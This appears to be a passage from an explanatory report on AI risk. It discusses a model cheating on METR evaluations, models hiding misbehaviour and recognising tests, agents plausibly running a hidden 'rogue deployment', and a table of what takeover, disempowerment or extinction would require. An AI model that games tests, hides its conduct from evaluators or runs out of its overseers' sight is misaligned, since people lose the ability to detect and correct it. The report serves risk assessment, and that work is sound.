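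The cheating may be more informative than the horizon, because a model that looks for loopholes in a test could also look for loopholes in the rules that restrict it. A score that counts cheating as failure hardly reflects this ability. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the bad behavior, but said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

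Small steps toward losing control of AI require much less capability than a takeover. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it is plausible that agents at the leading developers were already able to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge, and had a reason to do so. Such a group would still use the company's computers and electricity, and the company could shut the group down after discovering it.

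### Outcomes and requirements

The table applies these requirements to the AI in the question. It assumes the robots and institutions of late 2026, and an AI that would bring about each outcome if it could. "Delegated power" means control that people have voluntarily given the AI, as in gradual disempowerment.

| Outcome | What it requires | Weak reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe with ten million or more deaths | Control of very destructive weapons, or influence over the people who control them | Possible but unlikely for one AI; easier with many copies or delegated power | Only with delegated power |
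| Permanent disempowerment | Work good enough for people to hand over important decisions, and no realistic way for them to take the decisions back | Has the ability; people have not handed over nearly enough | The same, and several narrow systems could do it together |
| Takeover that still relies on human workers | Control of armed forces and essential services, and a way to keep millions of people working | Lacks the control, unless it gets it through delegated power | Lacks the control, and could not threaten or persuade workers who refused |
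| Survival without people | Robots that can run the whole supply chain, and continued invention | Lacks the robots; many copies might eventually invent them | Could last only as long as its equipment and spare parts |
| Extinction | RAND's four requirements: the goal, physical control, persuasion and concealment, and operation without people | Lacks physical control and cannot operate without people | Also lacks persuasion, which would matter less if it already controlled a robot workforce |
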